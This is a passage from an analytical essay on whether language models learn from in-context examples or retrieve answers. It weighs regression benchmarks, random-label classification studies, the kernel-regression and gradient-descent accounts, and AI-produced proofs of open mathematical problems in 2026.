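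Numerical regression gives a clearer result for at least one model. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models on linear and nonlinear functions. Each prompt listed 50 examples as text, with labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output", and ended with a new input. They instructed the models to output only a number and repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds.

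In one linear task, three inputs came from a standard Gaussian distribution, but only one affected the output. Its weight was uniformly random between 0 and 100. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Always guessing 0 would give an error of about 40. The error of linear regression is about as low as the data allow, because the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimal places. Rounding shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, which changes the output by about 0.125 with an average weight of 50.

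Claude 3 Opus is too accurate to have averaged outputs from the prompt. About 4% of queries should have a relevant input beyond the range of the 50 examples. The correct answer then lies outside the range of the outputs in the prompt, so no average of them can equal it. For these queries, the answer would differ from the nearest output by about 20 on average. Averaging would therefore add about 0.8 to the mean error from these queries alone, over five times Claude's total of 0.14. Only about four of the 100 queries would be of this kind, but a single typical one would be enough to push the mean error above 0.14.

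The same argument does not work for GPT-4. Its error of 2.26 is close to the error of roughly 2.6 from copying the example with the nearest value of the relevant input. The same prompts therefore lead to different conclusions about two leading language models of the same period, so one cannot assume that a finding about one model holds for another.

Vacareanu and colleagues also tried nonlinear functions. Some were standard benchmarks from 1991, and the researchers added five of their own in case the models had already encountered the standard ones. One of the new functions was

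$$y = x + 10\sin\!\left(\frac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\!\left(\frac{6\pi x}{100}\right),$$

with $x$ uniformly random between 0 and 100. Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models.

Nafar and colleagues object that this does not avoid data contamination, where the training data contains the test problems or something close to them. They argue that familiar expressions can closely approximate the supposedly new formulas. For example, they approximate this same function, in different units, with a straight line.

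A straight line approximates the function poorly. Without the waves, the typical error is about 10 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the language models beat linear regression, which fits exactly such a line. A stronger objection is that 50 examples cover only two and a half waves of the sine and three of the cosine, so a method that interpolates between neighbouring examples could do very well without knowing the formula. The models did worse on functions produced by randomly initialised neural networks, which have no familiar formula.

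Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models, Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They drew random functions of one to four inputs from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, with a kernel that sets how smooth each function tends to be. The models received up to 49 noisy examples. Their errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and stayed well below the expected error of copying the nearest example. The researchers conclude that the models do more than recall information from earlier in the prompt.

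The comparison with copying is weaker evidence than it looks. Akata and colleagues give both the functions and the noise a variance of 0.001. Always answering 0 has a mean absolute error of about 0.036. Copying an example with exactly the same input as the query has the same expected error, because the example and the correct answer each contain their own noise. Copying an example with a more distant input has a larger expected error. A model could therefore beat the nearest-neighbour rule by answering close to the average, without learning anything about the function.

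Gaussian-process regression is the harder standard. If the function were known, only the noise would be left to predict, and the error would be about 0.025. But Gaussian-process regression is a fuller form of kernel regression, and its prediction is still a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt. For the kernels in this experiment, that prediction returns to the prior average of 0 as the query moves away from all the examples. Matching it is evidence that a model combines examples well, but the model could still be interpolating among them. Interpolation would not explain Claude's accurate answers beyond the range of its examples.

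Akata and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model further on smooth functions, changing only a small set of added weights. Its error on new functions moved closer to that of Gaussian-process regression. This fits the frozen GPT-2 result, where a little direct training also improved on what ordinary training had achieved.

### Real data with and without names

A language model can't use most of what it knows when the functions are invented. Nafar and colleagues instead measured how much that knowledge contributes, using three public datasets: the chance that an Indian student gains admission to a graduate programme, the annual medical costs of people in the United States, and the price of a used Toyota or Maserati. LLaMA 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received 10, 30 or 100 examples with one to three features and predicted the outputs for 300 other cases.

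The researchers presented each problem in three main versions. The named version used descriptive names for the features and the output, such as mileage and price. The anonymised version labelled them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and "Output". The randomised version kept the accurate names but replaced the outputs in the examples with random numbers that had a realistic average and spread.

The models consistently made their worst predictions when the examples had random outputs, and adding more of these examples made the predictions worse. This would not happen to a model that used the examples only to recognise the topic. When the feature names were removed but the outputs were genuine, the models did better than a rule that always predicts the dataset's average, so they could learn from the numbers without the names.

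Names still helped. With ten examples, predictions were much more accurate with the real names than with anonymised ones, and they generally beat both ridge regression and random forests. With 100 examples, the methods converged. Replacing the real names with unrelated ones (such as "married" in place of "smoker") gave the same results as anonymising them. Nafar and colleagues conclude that language models combine recall with learning, in proportions that depend on the prompt. This resembles Bayesian inference, where prior knowledge matters most when data are scarce.

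Anonymising the features may not remove all prior knowledge, because the numbers themselves could have been in the training data. Nafar and colleagues suspect this for the insurance and car datasets, where extra features improved the models' predictions by amounts that did not match the features' importance. The pattern was absent in the admissions data, which the models were least likely to have encountered. This gives their suspicion some support, but they measured importance with a random forest, and a language model could benefit from a feature that a forest uses little.

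The order of the examples also affected the predictions. When the researchers sorted the examples by output, accuracy fell, most sharply with 100 examples. Ascending order raised the average prediction and descending order lowered it, as if the models were partly continuing a sequence. Least squares and a similarity-weighted average both give the same answer in any order, so this result is evidence against the models computing either one exactly.

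Data from after a model's training cutoff provide a cleaner test, because the model cannot have memorised the individual examples. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) uses New York sales from May and June 2026 to test models that include Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data end in January 2026. The models only supply prior beliefs for a separate statistical regression, so the study does not test whether they can do the regression themselves. But the same sales could be put in a prompt to test this.

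Many newer systems can write and run code, which raises another problem. A model that passes the examples to a standard least-squares program will give an excellent answer, but the program does the regression. Rezaee separates such cases from those where the language model does the computation itself. He concludes that, wherever researchers have tested directly, apparent parity between language models and specialised ones comes from contamination, unequal information or computation outside the model. That conclusion is about replacing specialised models in general, and it does not rule out competent regression, such as Claude's, on a small problem.

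### Prompts with the wrong labels

The strongest early evidence that prompts mainly indicate a known task came from text classification. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. They classified texts with each model in two ways, choosing either the most probable label given the text or the label that made the text most probable.

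Random labels reduced performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Other changes often reduced performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences led to a drop of 3 to 16 points in most settings. When the models chose labels directly, replacing the set of labels with random English words led to a drop of 5 to 16 points.

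Min and colleagues infer that the models can take the relation between inputs and labels from training and use the examples mainly to identify the format, the topic and the possible answers. They write that if learning means picking up that relation from the prompt, their findings suggest that language models do not learn new tasks at test time. They accept that the models do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the format and the kind of input.

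A regression network would fail if the example outputs were random, because they would contain no information about $w$ and no method could beat guessing 0. A language model that can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones does not need the labels, but a regression network can infer a random weight vector only from the examples.

One of the six models, MetaICL, supports this explanation. Its developers trained it specifically for in-context learning, on a large collection of text tasks. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than they did for the other models. Training for in-context learning therefore does not guarantee that a model will use the outputs in its prompt. In regression, a model trained this way uses them because nothing else in the prompt can substitute for them.

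Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine tasks. They measured both accuracy and the probability the models gave the correct label, and varied the number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the context window. Wherever a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always made it worse. For LLaMA-2-70B, random labels reduced the typical probability of the correct label by about 40% on film reviews and 55% on news topics.

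The two sets of results are compatible. Kossen and colleagues note that accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much less certain. They also note that random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows, and Min and colleagues usually used only 16. Larger models also reacted more strongly to random labels, and only one of the six models Min and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion parameters. On some of their tasks, the models may have been close to guessing, so accuracy could not fall much further. Min and colleagues themselves report a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on financial news.

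Kossen and colleagues then built a task that no model could have memorised. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models who had written each one. All the models except one small Falcon model did better than chance. The models may have learned from training how writing styles differ, but not which of these two people wrote in which style.

A model cannot recall the answer here, but it could still compare the new message with those in the prompt and choose the author of the most similar ones. The experiment therefore rules out only one of the three kinds of lookup, recall from training, whereas Claude's regression result counts against averaging within the prompt.

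The models' training also limited what they could learn from the prompt. When the researchers swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" in every example, accuracy on the swapped task rose well above chance, but the models remained less certain than with the usual labels. The gap persisted up to the longest prompts the models could take. With neutral labels such as A and B, either assignment was equally easy to learn. The models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning uses the labels but differs from a conventional learning algorithm, in which enough evidence would override the initial preference.

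### Weighted votes and gradient descent

In another retrieval account, the model searches within the prompt. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that a language model takes a weighted vote among the examples' labels, giving more weight to examples similar to the query. This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator applied to text instead of numbers. They prove that, for a simplified model of language, the Bayes-optimal answer approaches this vote as the number of examples grows, apart from an error that depends on how far the task differs from the training data.

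To test the idea on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, researchers recorded how much each attention head attended to each example in film-review prompts. They then averaged the examples' labels, weighted by each head's attention. The averages from the best heads matched up to 89.2% of the model's predictions and up to 86.4% of the correct labels. GPT-J was right 89.6% of the time. If a head and the model were this accurate but made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on only about 79% of reviews, so their accuracy alone doesn't explain how often they agree.

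The result is limited evidence of lookup. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and the best of so many will match the model's output partly by chance. The matching heads also lie in layers 16 to 21, after earlier layers have processed the text. If the earlier layers already encode whether each review is favourable, a vote among "similar" reviews only connects that information to the right label word. Calling this last step retrieval does not explain how the earlier layers classified the reviews.

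The account also conflicts with the findings of Min and colleagues. If a model's answer were a vote among the labels in the prompt, random labels would make the answer close to random. If the model instead ignored those labels and relied on training, random labels would have little effect. This would still be retrieval, but from training rather than from the prompt. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why models are robust to random labels or why the order of the examples matters, and suggest that language models also rely on other cues in the text.

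Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenge the main alternative to retrieval, which is that transformers learn from the prompt by gradient descent. Much of the case for this view comes from networks trained on regression prompts, like those of von Oswald and colleagues, or from weights that researchers constructed by hand. Shen and colleagues argue that neither resembles a language model trained on ordinary text. They compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's output probabilities differently and responded differently to the order of the examples. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still calls the idea that each layer performs one gradient step a debated hypothesis.

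These doubts are well founded, but they are not evidence that language models look answers up, since a model could estimate a rule from examples without using gradient descent. No one has traced how Claude 3 Opus calculated its accurate regression answers, so the only evidence that it used an estimate of the weight is the answers themselves.

### Proofs of open problems

The AI proofs of 2026 are more direct evidence about what language models can do, because language models produced them and they settle questions no human had answered. In October, for example, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of approximation algorithms, with a version for the proof checker Lean. A model cannot recall a finished proof that does not exist, and the checker ensures that each step follows from the previous ones. But a valid new proof may still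 combine known lemmas and techniques. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks this proof introduces a completely new construction. An AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined relied more visibly on existing work. The expert committee that accepted it said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human results behind the proof. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known parts, and finding a combination that works still requires search. The proofs therefore rule out lookup of a complete answer, but they leave open how much of each argument came from recombining stored pieces, which is the kind of retrieval that Kambhampati and Chollet describe.
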